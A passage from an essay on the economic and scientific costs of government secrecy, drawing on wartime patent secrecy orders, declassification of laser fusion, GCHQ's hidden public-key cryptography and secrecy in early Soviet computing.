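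Some owners had good reason to be wary of another secrecy order. National Cash Register had to pursue its British patent application or lose it, but the American order forbade this. Bush reported that OSRD's contractors feared foreign companies would reach world markets before them.

Secrecy orders also kept some products off the market. Gross took 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war and looked for them in five Du Pont product catalogs. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference was gone. Although the inventors went a few years without sales, the cost to the economy could have been small, because the catalogs cover one company and customers may have bought a substitute from another.

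### The Invention Secrecy Act

The wartime power ran until 1952. Congress had passed the Invention Secrecy Act in 1951, and it still governs secrecy orders. Wartime orders had no expiry date, but the Act requires orders to be renewed each year. It also lets inventors appeal to the Secretary of Commerce after the Patent Office turns down a petition.

A secrecy order covers the invention as well as the application. According to the USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), it applies to any other application, earlier or later, that contains a significant part of the same subject matter. A second inventor who arrives at the idea independently can therefore fall under the first inventor's order.

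Secrecy orders are much rarer now than during the war. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office received 5.8 million applications and issued 1,171 orders, or about one per 5,000 applications. In 2012 the House of Representatives had the Patent Office ask for comments on extending the orders to inventions that mattered for economic security, so that American firms would profit first. Companies objected that this would deprive inventors of information and drive research out of the patent system. As of 2019 the government had not adopted the idea.

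De Rassenfosse and colleagues found the 41 percent drop in citations by studying orders under this Act on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. They matched the secret applications with open ones from the same technology class and year, which they found by searching the work of examiners who had handled both kinds. The main comparison had 505 older patents behind secret applications and 1,244 behind open ones.

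The older patents that the secret applications built on received about 1.35 fewer citations while the order was in force, against an average of 3.3. Counting five more years after publication raised the shortfall from 41 to 45 percent, so the lost work was not made up later. A statistical model better suited to small counts gave a shortfall of 29 percent during the order and 33 percent with the later years included. Counting patents with similar text instead of citations gave about a quarter. A loss of between a quarter and two-fifths is a fairer summary than 41 percent alone. The test on orders shorter than a year found no detectable difference, but it was too noisy to rule out a modest bias.

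Citations from patent classes that had received secrecy orders fell by 42 percent, and citations from classes that had never received one fell by 38 percent. The losses extended to people who probably had no idea that a secret existed. Fear of an order among inventors near the secret does not fully explain this pattern, because the drop should then have been concentrated in the sensitive classes.

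The study found a large drop in citations among organizations more than 500 kilometers from the older patent's owner, but no clear drop among closer ones. Nearby engineers can learn about a line of work through colleagues and shared problems, while those farther away depend more on publications.

### Secrecy among cleared contractors

Gross found no citation loss for owners who had OSRD contracts. Their secret patents from 1945 were cited no more than their secret patents from 1940. The estimate is imprecise and does not rule out an effect of about six percentage points, but it is hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the other owners suffered. Contractors with many secret applications also did not leave their fields after the war.

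The best explanation is probably that contractors could still share their secret inventions. They could ask permission to disclose an invention, especially to military suppliers, so the firms most likely to use it could still learn about it. Contractors also had a customer who wanted the work to continue. And when the government released much of its wartime research starting in 1946, it may have publicized contractors' inventions at about the same time, regardless of the year they were filed. Gross can't separate these explanations. Some of the owners he counts as outsiders may also have worked directly for the Army or Navy, which would make the comparison less clear.

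Security clearances do not fully prevent the harm from secrecy. Gross sorted patents by who owned the secret, which doesn't show which readers went without it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues sorted the later patents by who did the citing. Even citations from Defense Department research contractors fell by about 27 percent, compared with about 72 percent for everyone else. A firm with a defense contract may have nobody cleared for a particular secret, and need-to-know rules can keep even a cleared employee from seeing it.

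The wartime contractors also worked under looser rules than the Manhattan Project. Its patents, which Gross excluded, typically took almost 12 years to come out. His result is good evidence that secrecy does less harm when the holder can get permission to share, but it doesn't show whether strict compartmentalization would have done the contractors as little harm.

The Patent Office still distinguishes between these kinds of secrecy. Some orders require the owner to handle the application like a classified document but let the owner share the invention under the rules for classified information. The strictest type forbids disclosure to anyone without the Patent Office's written consent, although the office often attaches a permit that relaxes it. According to Aftergood, more than a quarter of the new orders in fiscal 2024 were of the strictest type. None went to private inventors, compared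 with a fifth the year before. Inventors without government ties now seldom receive an order, but firms outside defense still can't read what the contractors have invented.

### What the orders hid

The orders seem to have kept technology out of print. Gross took the new words from wartime patent titles and tracked how often they appeared in the full text of other patents and in the millions of books Google scanned. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more or less common than other new words. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years. Words from patents that officials had reviewed and left open showed no such jump in books.

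This is fairly strong evidence that the public did not read about the inventions during the war, but weaker evidence that the patent orders were the reason, because ordinary classification covered much of the same technology and ended or loosened around the same time. Printed words also can't show what spies passed on.

The opposite change, in which technical details became easier to get, gives some idea of who benefits from disclosure. American law requires firms to get approval from the Federal Communications Commission before selling products that could interfere with radio signals. The application includes photographs, circuit diagrams and parts lists. Until 1998 people had to request these individually. Then the commission began putting new applications online.

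Trlifaj (2025), in *Government Transparency and Innovation*, counted the later products that used the same combination of radio frequencies within five years of the first product to use it. Trlifaj compared rivals' products with the original firm's own, since a firm learns nothing from its own file. Over the next ten years, rivals' follow-on products rose to about twice what they would otherwise have been, and to almost four times for products approved in the first four years.

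The effect had vanished by the eighth year, perhaps because firms learned to protect themselves. They could ask the commission to withhold some documents as trade secrets, and the share that did so rose from 9 percent in 1993 to 71 percent in 2003, although the increase began before the files went online. Firms whose files were exposed were also somewhat less likely to release products in later years.

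Foreign rivals gained the most. When an American firm had introduced the original product, follow-on products from other American firms rose by 48 percent, though the evidence for this is weak. Those from countries that had joined the World Trade Organization before 1998 rose by 80 percent. Firms in China brought out nearly seven times as many as they otherwise would have, and firms in Taiwan nearly thirteen times as many, but China and Taiwan joined in 2001 and 2002, which probably inflates both figures. American firms' follow-on products to foreign firms' inventions also rose more than fourfold. These results suggest that when a country leads in a technology, openness can help its followers more than its own firms.

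The study is a limited guide to military secrets. Two phones can share frequencies without either maker copying the other, because both must work on the same network, though Trlifaj did control for products that used 3G, 4G and Wi-Fi. The products were also on sale, so a rival could buy one and take it apart. Making files that were already public easier to reach had a surprisingly large effect, which suggests that documents available only on request help inventors much less than published ones.

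### What patents can show about military strength

Citations show whether later inventors worked on similar things, but not whether a radar had a longer range or a bomber arrived sooner. An improvement that went straight into wartime aircraft could have been very valuable to the Air Force without ever being cited, and a missing citation might represent either a better fuse or a better kitchen appliance that was never invented.

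Citations also miss much of the military work. If an engineer built on a secret invention and the result was secret too, the new patent would not appear until officials lifted its order. De Rassenfosse and colleagues got similar results after excluding citations from organizations that had received orders, so the loss among ordinary firms looks real, but the effect inside secret programs could have been better or worse.

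The evidence suggests that secrecy orders in the Second World War did the armed forces little harm. Much of the government's weapons research went through OSRD contractors, where Gross found no loss, and the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war. He cautions that there is no clean comparison group, so those fields might have grown faster without the orders. The evidence of harm is mainly among small companies without contracts. According to an earlier version of his paper, newcomers' share of patents in the most affected fields fell by nearly 10 percent after the war and took almost a decade to recover. Such a loss could weaken the military many years later in a country that relies on civilian industry for its next generation of weapons, but nobody has traced the effects that far.

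The military advantage of secrecy also depends on what the rival would have done with the information. De Rassenfosse and colleagues left foreign citations out of their main counts, so the 41 percent loss they found covers only American invention. Gross showed that the wartime secrets stayed out of print, but no one has estimated how much German or Japanese engineers would have gained from reading them.

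## Research fields that were opened and fields that stayed closed

A patent secrecy order hides one invention, but governments also close whole fields of research and sometimes reopen them. In 1970 a group of American defense scientists argued that opening fields had sped up their progress and that secrecy probably slowed it. They gave no figures, and factors other than openness could explain much of the growth they described.

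### The 1970 Task Force on Secrecy

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on research, set up the task force in late 1969. Its chairman was Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences. Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, was a member. He and several others had done secret work, so they knew the system they were criticizing.

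The Defense Science Board (1970), in a report to the secretary of defense, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average. It advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital, because rivals steal information, learn of it through leaks, or discover it themselves. As evidence, it said that Britain and China had both developed hydrogen weapons quickly despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. But Britain tested its first in 1957 and China in 1967, five and almost fifteen years after the United States, and nobody knows how much sooner they would have succeeded with the American designs. The five-year estimate is probably about right for discoveries that several countries are close to making. It looks too short for details that nobody else is looking for, such as the carbon measurement that American physicists kept from Germany.

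If secrets last only a few years, classifying them for longer mainly holds back the country's own people. At the time, most Top Secret technical information took twelve years to become public. The task force wanted officials to set a release date whenever they classified a document, usually one to five years ahead. It also judged, without calculating the figure, that the government could cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent and then guard the rest more strictly.

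The task force wanted research and most early development to be open. It thought secrecy did the most good near the "blueprint" stage, when engineers are preparing detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, which companies also hide from competitors. Once the armed forces had deployed a weapon, so many people would know about it that officials could relax the rules, except for information about its weaknesses. The task force also accepted secrecy for war plans and intelligence sources, since releasing a war plan would not help engineers.

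A later task force of the same board, chaired by Texas Instruments president J. Fred Bucy, studied what the United States should stop other countries from buying. It also concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered most, according to Wallerstein's *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, an appendix to a National Academy of Sciences report.

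The 1970 task force especially criticized special access programs, which it thought "more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs." In the Second World War, most of the best scientists worked full time on secret defense research, so even a short access list could include people with very different expertise. By 1970, most of the best scientists had at most a loose connection to military work. The task force examined one special access program, Eighth Card, which was developing high-energy laser weapons, and concluded that special access should never have applied to it. The report doesn't explain what Eighth Card had lost, so its conclusion is an expert opinion about a single case. The field was heavily classified. A company near Boston demonstrated a new type of high-power laser in 1966, but it stayed classified until 1970. By then it had exceeded 100 kilowatts, but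 one of its developers could report only 50, according to a history published by Optica.

The report's most radical idea was that the United States might gain more than it lost by giving up all secrecy, even if no other country did. The members argued that a determined adversary can usually get through the secrecy of an open society, so secrecy works best against friends. But they agreed that full openness was not practical at the time because Congress and the public would not accept it. They did not claim to have settled whether it would help the Soviet Union too much.

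### Three fields that grew in the open

The task force gave three examples of fields that had benefited from openness, with one sentence for each.

In 1946 the United States decided to release its wartime research on microwave electronics and computers, which the task force credited with greatly increasing the American lead in both. Microwaves are the short radio waves that made precise radar possible, and the main American center for microwave research was the Radiation Laboratory at MIT. After the war its staff wrote up what they had learned in 28 volumes that any engineer could buy. Wallerstein, who cautioned that he had not been able to verify every event he described, called their publication an enormous benefit to universities and industry at home and abroad, including in the Soviet Union.

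If Soviet engineers used the same radar books, American work could have sped up without the American lead growing. The lead probably did grow, because the United States had more engineers and companies able to use the material. But many of those engineers had worked on radar during the war and would have taken their know-how to new jobs without the books. The armed forces also kept buying radar, and much of European and Japanese industry was in ruins. The release was also selective, as the wartime research office printed only 250 copies of its summary reports and kept them under tight restrictions.

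The U.S. Army announced in February 1946 that the University of Pennsylvania had built it an electronic calculating machine, ENIAC. That summer the university gave a course of lectures on how to design better ones. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University attended, and his computer, EDSAC, ran its first program in May 1949, about two years before the machine that the Pennsylvania group had been designing. So openness at first helped a foreign group overtake the Americans who had taught it. The United States took a commanding lead in the 1950s, when its armed forces and large companies bought computers in numbers that no other country matched. Openness probably helped many American firms enter the business, but it can't explain why they had so many customers.

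The second example was nuclear reactors. The task force wrote that work on their peaceful uses accelerated remarkably, in the United States and abroad, after a decision in the mid-1950s to declassify the field. The release was more gradual. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present (RDD-7)* shows that techniques for machining graphite were declassified as early as 1946, and some methods of producing uranium, graphite and heavy water in 1953. In 1956 the government released all the production technology for separating zirconium from hafnium. Zirconium makes a good casing for reactor fuel, but the hafnium found with it in nature absorbs the neutrons that keep a reactor running.

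The law changed at almost the same time. Until 1954 only the government could own a reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies own and operate them under license, and from 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear program, offered to share the cost of demonstration plants. Companies would have started building reactors after 1954 even if the government had released much less information, though they could hardly have done so with none.

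The first full-scale nuclear power station in the United States, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, also owed a lot to secret work. The Navy's reactor program designed it, starting from plans for an aircraft carrier reactor. Naval reactors have stayed classified, and the Navy has run submarines on them ever since. Secrecy evidently did not stop a well-funded program with a clear purpose from solving hard engineering problems, but openness let other companies use the results.

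The third example was the transistor, which was never classified. Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented it in December 1947 and announced it the following June. The task force said only that it was highly questionable whether transistors would have developed as successfully without essentially open research, and it was probably right. In 1952 Bell taught its manufacturing methods to companies that had paid $25,000 toward a license. One of them, Texas Instruments, was selling silicon transistors by 1954, and the Japanese company that became Sony took a license soon after the course.

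But AT&T had its own reasons to be generous. The government had sued it under antitrust law in 1949, and the 1956 settlement required it to license its existing patents to other American companies for free. The armed forces also bought many of the early transistors and paid for some of the production lines. The example also doesn't fit well with the task force's advice to keep manufacturing techniques secret, because Bell taught exactly those techniques. If the armed forces had classified them, defense contractors could probably have gone on improving the transistor, as Gross's wartime contractors did with their secret inventions, but a radio maker in Tokyo could not have started working on it.

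### Laser fusion

One member of the task force thought laser fusion should be opened faster. In laser fusion, a laser squeezes a tiny pellet of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, so hard that their nuclei fuse and release energy before the pellet flies apart. Compression matters most because the laser energy needed falls with the square of the fuel's density, so fuel that is ten times denser needs about a hundredth of the energy.

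John Nuckolls, a young weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory in California, calculated in June 1960 that a milligram of fusion fuel could be ignited by compressing it. He describes this work on inertial confinement fusion (ICF), as the method is now called, in *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF* (Nuckolls, 2007). The calculations were secret because they used computer codes written for hydrogen bombs, which also compress their fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classification Bulletin WNP-23* (1969) restricted fusion that depended on this kind of compression but left fusion in magnetic fields open.

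Ray Kidder ran Livermore's first laser fusion program from 1962. In *Laser Fusion* (Kidder, 2006), he recalls that he and his colleagues had simulated laser-driven compression by 1964 but could not discuss its importance in public until late 1971. In the meantime they could publish on heating fuel without compressing it. Kidder thought other researchers must have found it very odd that Livermore seemed to ignore such a basic point.

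The best argument for keeping the field closed came from Carl Haussmann, a senior manager at Livermore and one of Nuckolls's strongest supporters. Five months after the task force reported, he pointed out in a memo, *Classification of Laser-Induced Thermonuclear Explosives* (Haussmann, 1970), that most early experiments would need only a laboratory and trivial amounts of nuclear material. A country that wants an ordinary atomic bomb must first make plutonium or enriched uranium, which is expensive and hard to hide. Without that obstacle, private organizations might get the technology as well as governments. He concluded that "very little unclassified latitude is permissible", although he knew that people hoping for cheap electricity wanted to work in the open. So far his fear has not come true, partly because the lasers that ignite fusion pellets turned out to need a building the size of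 a stadium, which nobody could be sure of in 1970.

The Atomic Energy Commission opened part of laser fusion research, but accounts differ on why. Nuckolls says he proposed in 1970 that it declassify his calculations for a bare drop of fuel, since a plain drop reveals nothing about bomb design. Kidder says the ban on discussing compression ended after the Soviet physicist Nikolai Basov told a conference in September 1971 that lasers could compress fuel 100 to 1,000 times. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Inverse that the cause was patent applications by Keith Brueckner, a former weapons physicist working on the same idea for a private company. These explanations are compatible. By 1971 the idea was spreading outside Livermore, and secrecy was protecting less of it each year.

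Teller, Nuckolls and their colleagues presented the work at a conference in Montreal in May 1972 and published a paper in *Nature* that September. Kidder says that scientists treated it as a breakthrough and that interest rose sharply in the United States and abroad. That year the University of Rochester was promoting a joint project with industry and government, according to *Special Atomic Energy Commission*, by the university's Laboratory for Laser Energetics. In 1974 Brueckner's company, KMS Fusion, and Livermore both produced fusion with lasers. Livermore's laser fusion scientists began to publish most of their work. At universities they faced hard questions from physicists who had no stake in the program, such as Feynman and Hans Bethe.

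Some of this growth had causes other than the opening. Rochester already had a laser fusion program in 1969. Kidder says the Arab oil embargo of late 1973 also gave the field a powerful boost by making new energy sources urgent. Livermore got most of its laser money from the weapons program, which would have kept paying for secret work.

The partial opening also misled the public. The *Nature* paper suggested that a laser pulse of about one kilojoule might produce an equal amount of fusion energy, and KMS Fusion predicted that it would reach this point before the end of 1973, but it did not. In 1966, Kidder's secret simulations had put the energy needed for ignition and a modest gain at three megajoules, three thousand times as much. Nuckolls had told the Atomic Energy Commission in late 1971 that several megajoules should be enough for a different, high-gain target, in which the laser heats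 the inside of a small metal case and X-rays from its walls compress the fuel. This method, called indirect drive, resembled a hydrogen bomb and was still secret. Outsiders could therefore study the optimistic calculation but not the more realistic alternative.

Teller wanted the government to go much further. In *Kicking the Secrecy Habit* (Teller, 1973), published in the New York Times, he urged the United States to give up all scientific and technical secrecy, on its own if necessary. He argued that secrecy "weakens our defense potential and it slows down the peaceful applications". His best evidence was magnetic fusion, which the United States and the Soviet Union had opened in 1958. By 1973 the most promising reactor design was the tokamak, a Soviet invention that American laboratories could adopt because Soviet scientists had worked on it in the open. Officials who consider only what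 a rival might take can easily overlook what a leading country might gain from the rival's ideas.

Indirect drive stayed closed much longer. Shortly after Livermore's first successful experiment with it in 1976, the Soviet scientist Leonid Rudakov visited and described an indirect-drive design of his own. The Americans were not allowed to tell him that they had been calculating such designs since 1960. The U.S. government admitted in 1980 that some fusion pellets used indirect drive, after trying to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It did not declassify most details of pellet design until December 1993.

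Japanese researchers had been publishing the details of their fuel pellets for years before the Department of Energy declassified parts of Livermore's laser fusion program, according to a Fusion Power Associates newsletter that opens with *Renewable Energy Groups Covet Fusion's Budget*. American scientists couldn't discuss theirs with foreigners, or even with other Americans who lacked the right clearance. In announcing the change, the department said that foreign work often duplicated earlier American results that had never been released, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). The declassification review took more than three years, mainly because State Department nonproliferation officials resisted it. Afterward, a 1995 review paper by the Livermore physicist John Lindl made public detailed results going back to the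 late 1970s, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

In those last years secrecy did harm and almost no good, at least for pellet designs that any country could read about in Japanese papers. It is much harder to show that secrecy delayed fusion overall. Livermore's main trouble in the late 1970s was that intense laser light stirred up the hot gas around the fuel, producing fast electrons that heated the fuel too early and made it hard to compress. Physicists had been publishing on these effects since the 1960s, so they were not secret. No existing machine was yet powerful enough for ignition, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990). More scientists with access to the classified work might have found a cheaper route, but nobody has identified one that secrecy hid.

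In December 2022 a laser at Livermore, using indirect drive, got more fusion energy out of a pellet than the roughly two megajoules the light had delivered. No magnetic fusion experiment had reached that point by then, although magnetic fusion research had been open since 1958. This makes it hard to argue that secrecy crippled laser fusion, though it doesn't show that secrecy helped, because the two methods pose different problems and have had different budgets.

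### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, Britain's code-making and code-breaking agency, kept a discovery secret and, as far as outsiders know, made no use of it for years. To send a coded message in 1970, the sender and receiver first had to share a secret key, which somebody usually had to deliver. James Ellis of GCHQ wrote an internal paper that year arguing that the receiver could instead hand out a key that anyone could use to lock a message, and keep a different key that unlocked it.

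In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding the primes from their product is extremely hard, so the receiver can publish the product and keep the primes private. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, described in reports of 1974 and 1976 how two people could agree on a secret key over a line that others were listening to.

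Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the same basic idea in 1976 without knowing of the British work. Three researchers at MIT soon found a method very close to Cocks's, now called RSA after their initials. Most regular security protocols on the internet are built on these ideas, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ said nothing publicly until December 1997, when it began to release its papers. Diffie accepted that the agency's mathematicians had made their discoveries independently, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

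Secrecy delayed the public discovery of public-key cryptography by at most six years, counting from Ellis's paper, or about three, counting from Cocks's method. The delay in using it was longer. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the first military device to use it, a secure telephone called the STU-III, appeared only in the 1980s, long after the academic work. A secret British device could have come earlier, but nobody has reported one.

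GCHQ hesitated because it was not sure that the method was foolproof, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*. The newsletter doesn't give a source, but the doubt would have been reasonable. People come to trust a code of this kind after many skilled people have tried to break it and failed. Mathematicians all over the world could attack RSA because it was public, while GCHQ had only its own staff and perhaps a few allies to test its method. Secrecy may therefore have kept the agency from resolving the doubt that stopped it from using the method. Outside researchers also published two other early public-key methods that GCHQ did not claim to have invented first.

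Other explanations could account for some of the delay. Computers of the early 1970s were slow at the arithmetic the method required, and armed forces could send keys by courier. Businesses and individuals who had never met needed the method most, but GCHQ did not work for them. Publication would also have made it harder for GCHQ to read other countries' messages, which is part of its job, by giving them better codes. But if GCHQ kept the method secret for that reason, it gained only a few years. Once academics had found the idea, the US codebreaking agency, the National Security Agency, could only ask them to submit papers for voluntary review before publication.

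### Markets and timing

The fields that opened grew faster on the whole, but they differed from the closed ones in more than secrecy. Computers, transistors and microwave equipment had commercial buyers within a few years. Laser fusion still has no commercial product, and cryptography had no large civilian market until computer networks spread. An open field without a market can move slowly, as magnetic fusion has, and a closed one with a determined military customer can do well, as naval reactors did. The task force mentioned neither case, and a list of open fields that succeeded can't show how often openness leads to success.

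The timing also weakens the comparison. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its power grid in June 1954, and Britain opened a full-scale nuclear power station in 1956, so the United States released much of its reactor technology when other countries already had their own. It opened laser compression after Basov had talked about it, and pellet design after the Japanese had published theirs. If officials tend to open a field when others are already catching up, some of the growth that follows would have happened anyway. Opening a field that late also gives rivals little, while the country's own scientists have gone without the information throughout the period of secrecy.

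The strongest evidence comes from cases where the same people worked on the same problem before and after the secrecy rules changed. In laser fusion, opening the field brought in universities and outside critics within about two years, although it is hard to show that this brought ignition any closer. In cryptography, outsiders who had never seen the secret work matched it within a few years and then put it to uses that GCHQ had not pursued. Neither case compares two countries that wanted the same technology equally, only one of which kept it closed. Computing comes closer to that comparison, because the Soviet military wanted fast computers as much as the American military did.

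## Soviet secrecy and Soviet computing

The Soviet Union finished its first electronic computer in December 1951, about two and a half years after EDSAC ran its first program in Cambridge, a short delay for a country still rebuilding from the war. But by 1967 it had slightly more than 1,000 computers, many of them outdated, while the United States had nearly 30,000. Shilov's *The Development of Computing in the USSR in Comparison with the USA* attributes these figures to a report by Colonel Anatoly Kitov, a computer specialist, to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

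The Soviet authorities hid the early computers from most of their own scientists and engineers, which might explain why the country could build computers but was so slow to put them into wide use. Weak suppliers, rivalry between ministries and a political campaign against some of the ideas that came with computers could also have contributed.

### Computers for weapons

Sergei Lebedev, an electrical engineer, began designing a computer in Kiev in late 1948. His group of 12 designers and 15 technicians built it in a war-damaged building outside the city. They called it MESM, from the Russian for "small electronic calculating machine". Its first practical task was computing probability tables for artillery. From November 1952 to July 1953, mathematicians from a Moscow institute that supported nuclear weapons and missile design ran nearly 50 million operations on it.

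Parts of the Soviet armed forces seem to have been content at first with mechanical and analogue calculators. The strongest demand for digital computers came from mathematicians and physicists in the nuclear program. The mathematician Mikhail Lavrentiev, an expert on explosions, reportedly wrote to Stalin about the value of computers for defense. In January 1950 the government secretly ordered large computers from two competing organizations, according to *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001). The Academy of Sciences was to build BESM, and the Ministry of Machine Building and Instrument Construction was to build Strela. Whichever finished first would win the right to mass-produce its machine. Lavrentiev took over the Academy's computer institute in Moscow that March and brought in Lebedev to design BESM.

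The ministry's Strela and the Academy's BESM were both working by 1953, but the Strela went into production first. The ministry built seven, most of which went to military users. The Academy had a single BESM, and an improved version went into production only in 1958.

### What the designers knew about each other

Secrecy kept some computer designers ignorant of each other's work. Malinovsky (2010) writes in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* that Nikolai Bruevich, who became acting director of the Academy's computer institute in July 1948, did not know about Lebedev's secret project in Kiev. The project had not yet begun when Bruevich took the post, since Lebedev's notes date its start to that October. But in September 1949 Bruevich set six scientists to work on basic computer circuits, such as counters and adders, that Lebedev's group had been developing for months. One of the six, Petr Golovistikov,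 remembered being astonished to learn how far the Kiev group had got. Bruevich brought him and Lebedev together at the laboratory in January 1950, so the six had been duplicating Kiev's work for about four months.

The leaders knew more about other Soviet projects, but they lacked technical details. In January 1951 Lebedev told a closed meeting in Kiev, whose minutes were top secret, about three other Soviet groups building computers. As late as 1955, an engineer at the Academy's institute complained about the ministry's design bureau: "We know more about foreign scientific research than about the domestic one". American and British designers published a great deal, and in 1949 a Soviet mathematics journal printed a full outline, based only on open Western sources, of how to build a computer that stores its own program.

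Some of the secrecy looks like a cover for competition. Lebedev had explained MESM in detail to the ministry's designers, but when he went to see Strela, the staff showed him a machine packed in boxes, ready to ship. Gerovitch thinks ministry officials may have used classification as a pretext to hide their work from the Academy. Even inside Lebedev's own institute, Lev Gutenmakher built a different type of computer in a laboratory closed to outsiders. Malinovsky saw it around 1954 and found it slow and unreliable. Few people ever learned much about it.

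The worst documented delay came from the ministry's control of parts. Lebedev had designed BESM to perform 10,000 operations a second, using special cathode-ray tubes as its memory, but the ministry gave the tubes only to Strela. Lebedev had to store numbers as pulses of sound in tubes of mercury instead, which cut BESM to about Strela's speed of 2,000 operations a second. He got the cathode-ray tubes around the end of 1954, after a commission had judged BESM the better design. Until then, the best Soviet computer had run at perhaps a fifth of its intended speed for more than a year and a half.

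Malinovsky had worked with Lebedev in Kiev and clearly admired him, so his account of the ministry may be too harsh. But even he says that BESM suffered more from rivalry than from secrecy. The ministry could have withheld the tubes just as easily if everyone had known about both machines.

### Who got time on the machines

Hardly any civilians could use the early Soviet computers. In a classified review in April 1953, designers at the ministry's bureau counted 20 American machines in use and two Soviet ones in trial operation. They noted that only some research centers in Moscow and Leningrad would get the new machines.

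In a second classified review, written in March 1955, Dmitry Panov of the Academy's institute reported that the United States had 2,284 electronic computers and the Soviet Union had four. Most of the American machines were small and Panov's Soviet figure was probably too low, but the difference was still enormous. At least six different Soviet computers had started running by then, including one that the nuclear weapons scientists had built for themselves. Panov may have left out the smaller ones, or he may not have known about all of them.

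In February 1955 the government created a computing center at the Academy of Sciences with two computers, a Strela and a BESM. It was the only nominally civilian computing center of the 1950s. A commission recommended that at least 20 percent of its time go to unclassified problems, but the commission's members were all leading defense researchers, who often divided the time among themselves. Georgii Grechko, later a cosmonaut, worked on the BESM and recalled that nuclear scientists used it by day and rocket designers by night. The rest of Soviet science got very little time, perhaps five minutes for astronomers and half an hour for the chemical industry.

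Declassifying the machines would not have freed much computer time, because even the weapons scientists were short of it. Mstislav Keldysh, whose institute did calculations for missiles and bombs, was on the commission and still protested in December 1955 that his 140 hours for the month were "clearly insufficient". Nikolai Bulganin, the head of the government, reportedly approved the list of problems every week. With so few computers, any government that put weapons first would have turned away most astronomers and chemists. But secrecy made it harder for those scientists to argue for more machines.

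### Hiding that the machines existed

In 1949 Fedor Maiorov, who headed a university department of computing machines in Moscow, submitted the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers. The censors blocked its publication. Two years later Maiorov appealed to the Communist Party's Central Committee, explaining that he had used only published sources and had described no Soviet designs. The party asked the ministry, which would agree only to a classified edition from the military's publishing house.

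Readers without clearance therefore could not buy a Soviet summary of facts that were already in print, but they could still get translations. Russian editions of Western technical books on computing usually appeared within two years of the originals, and Moscow State University based its first programming course on a translated Western survey. The ban on Maiorov's book probably hurt students outside Moscow most, because they had no such course and no computer to look at.

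The ministry and the Academy also fought over press coverage. In August 1951 Lavrentiev complained to the Central Committee that an article in a major paper would make foreigners think Soviet computing was ten years behind. A few weeks later the minister, Petr Parshin, complained that the same article had revealed too much. He requested and obtained a ban on any publicity about calculating machines without his ministry's knowledge.

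In July 1954 the Academy declassified BESM's existence and basic specifications, and soon showed the machine to visitors from India. The ministry objected that the Academy had no right to do this, and the party put off a public announcement. That December, Panov argued in a secret report that denying the existence of Soviet computers was like denying that the country had railroads. He also warned that if the Soviet Union hid its computers, its allies in Eastern Europe would have to ask the West for help, which would let Western agents into their laboratories.

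The Soviet Union first officially announced its high-speed computers in October 1955, at a conference in Darmstadt, West Germany, where its delegates gave some specifications of BESM and a newer machine, Ural. The Soviet press announced them only afterward. In December the New York Times reported on its front page that American visitors had found a Soviet computer equal to the best in the United States. Foreign specialists thus heard about BESM before most Soviet engineers did, more than two years after it began operating.

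The secrecy continued after the announcement. In 1967 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked mainly for the military, began publishing a review of Soviet computing based on open Soviet sources. *What Did the Americans Know?* cites anecdotal evidence that Soviet engineers read the review to find out what was happening in their own country.

### The campaign against cybernetics

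Soviet newspapers were meanwhile attacking some Western ideas about computers. In *Cybernetics* (1948), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener had argued that machines, animals and societies all regulate themselves by sending information and reacting to it. In May 1950 a Soviet journalist, Boris Agapov, ridiculed American enthusiasm for thinking machines. Others then attacked cybernetics as a false science that served imperialism. Gerovitch, who tells the story in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), thinks Agapov knew little about cybernetics beyond one issue of Time magazine, and possibly just its cover. Libraries then withdrew Wiener's book, so later critics mostly copied earlier ones.

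Computer designers protected themselves by changing their vocabulary, writing "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information". At the closed meeting in Kiev in January 1951, the chairman objected to Lebedev's term "logic operation", saying that a machine could not perform one. In a secret 1952 report that asked for more computers, Lebedev and Keldysh called comparisons between computers and the brain "totally absurd".

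The campaign did little harm to the machines. The critics approved of computers for scientific calculation and for automating factories, and the weapons scientists wanted little else. The campaign probably did more harm to other uses. Some engineers in the Moscow laboratory that built the small M-1 computer had read a copy of Wiener's book, and in 1954 two of them argued for wider uses, one suggesting economic planning. By the end of 1957 both were working on military computers. The laboratory began designing a computer for economic work only in the late 1950s.

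Secrecy made the campaign against cybernetics harder to answer. The best evidence that computers were useful was their work on bombs and missiles, which nobody could mention in print. Cybernetics recovered in August 1955, when three scientists from military computing defended it in the journal *Problems of Philosophy*, which had earlier published attacks on it. They had been able to read Wiener in the classified sections of military libraries. Biologists and economists without a clearance could not, and the Russian translation did not appear until 1958.

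### The cost of guarding secrets

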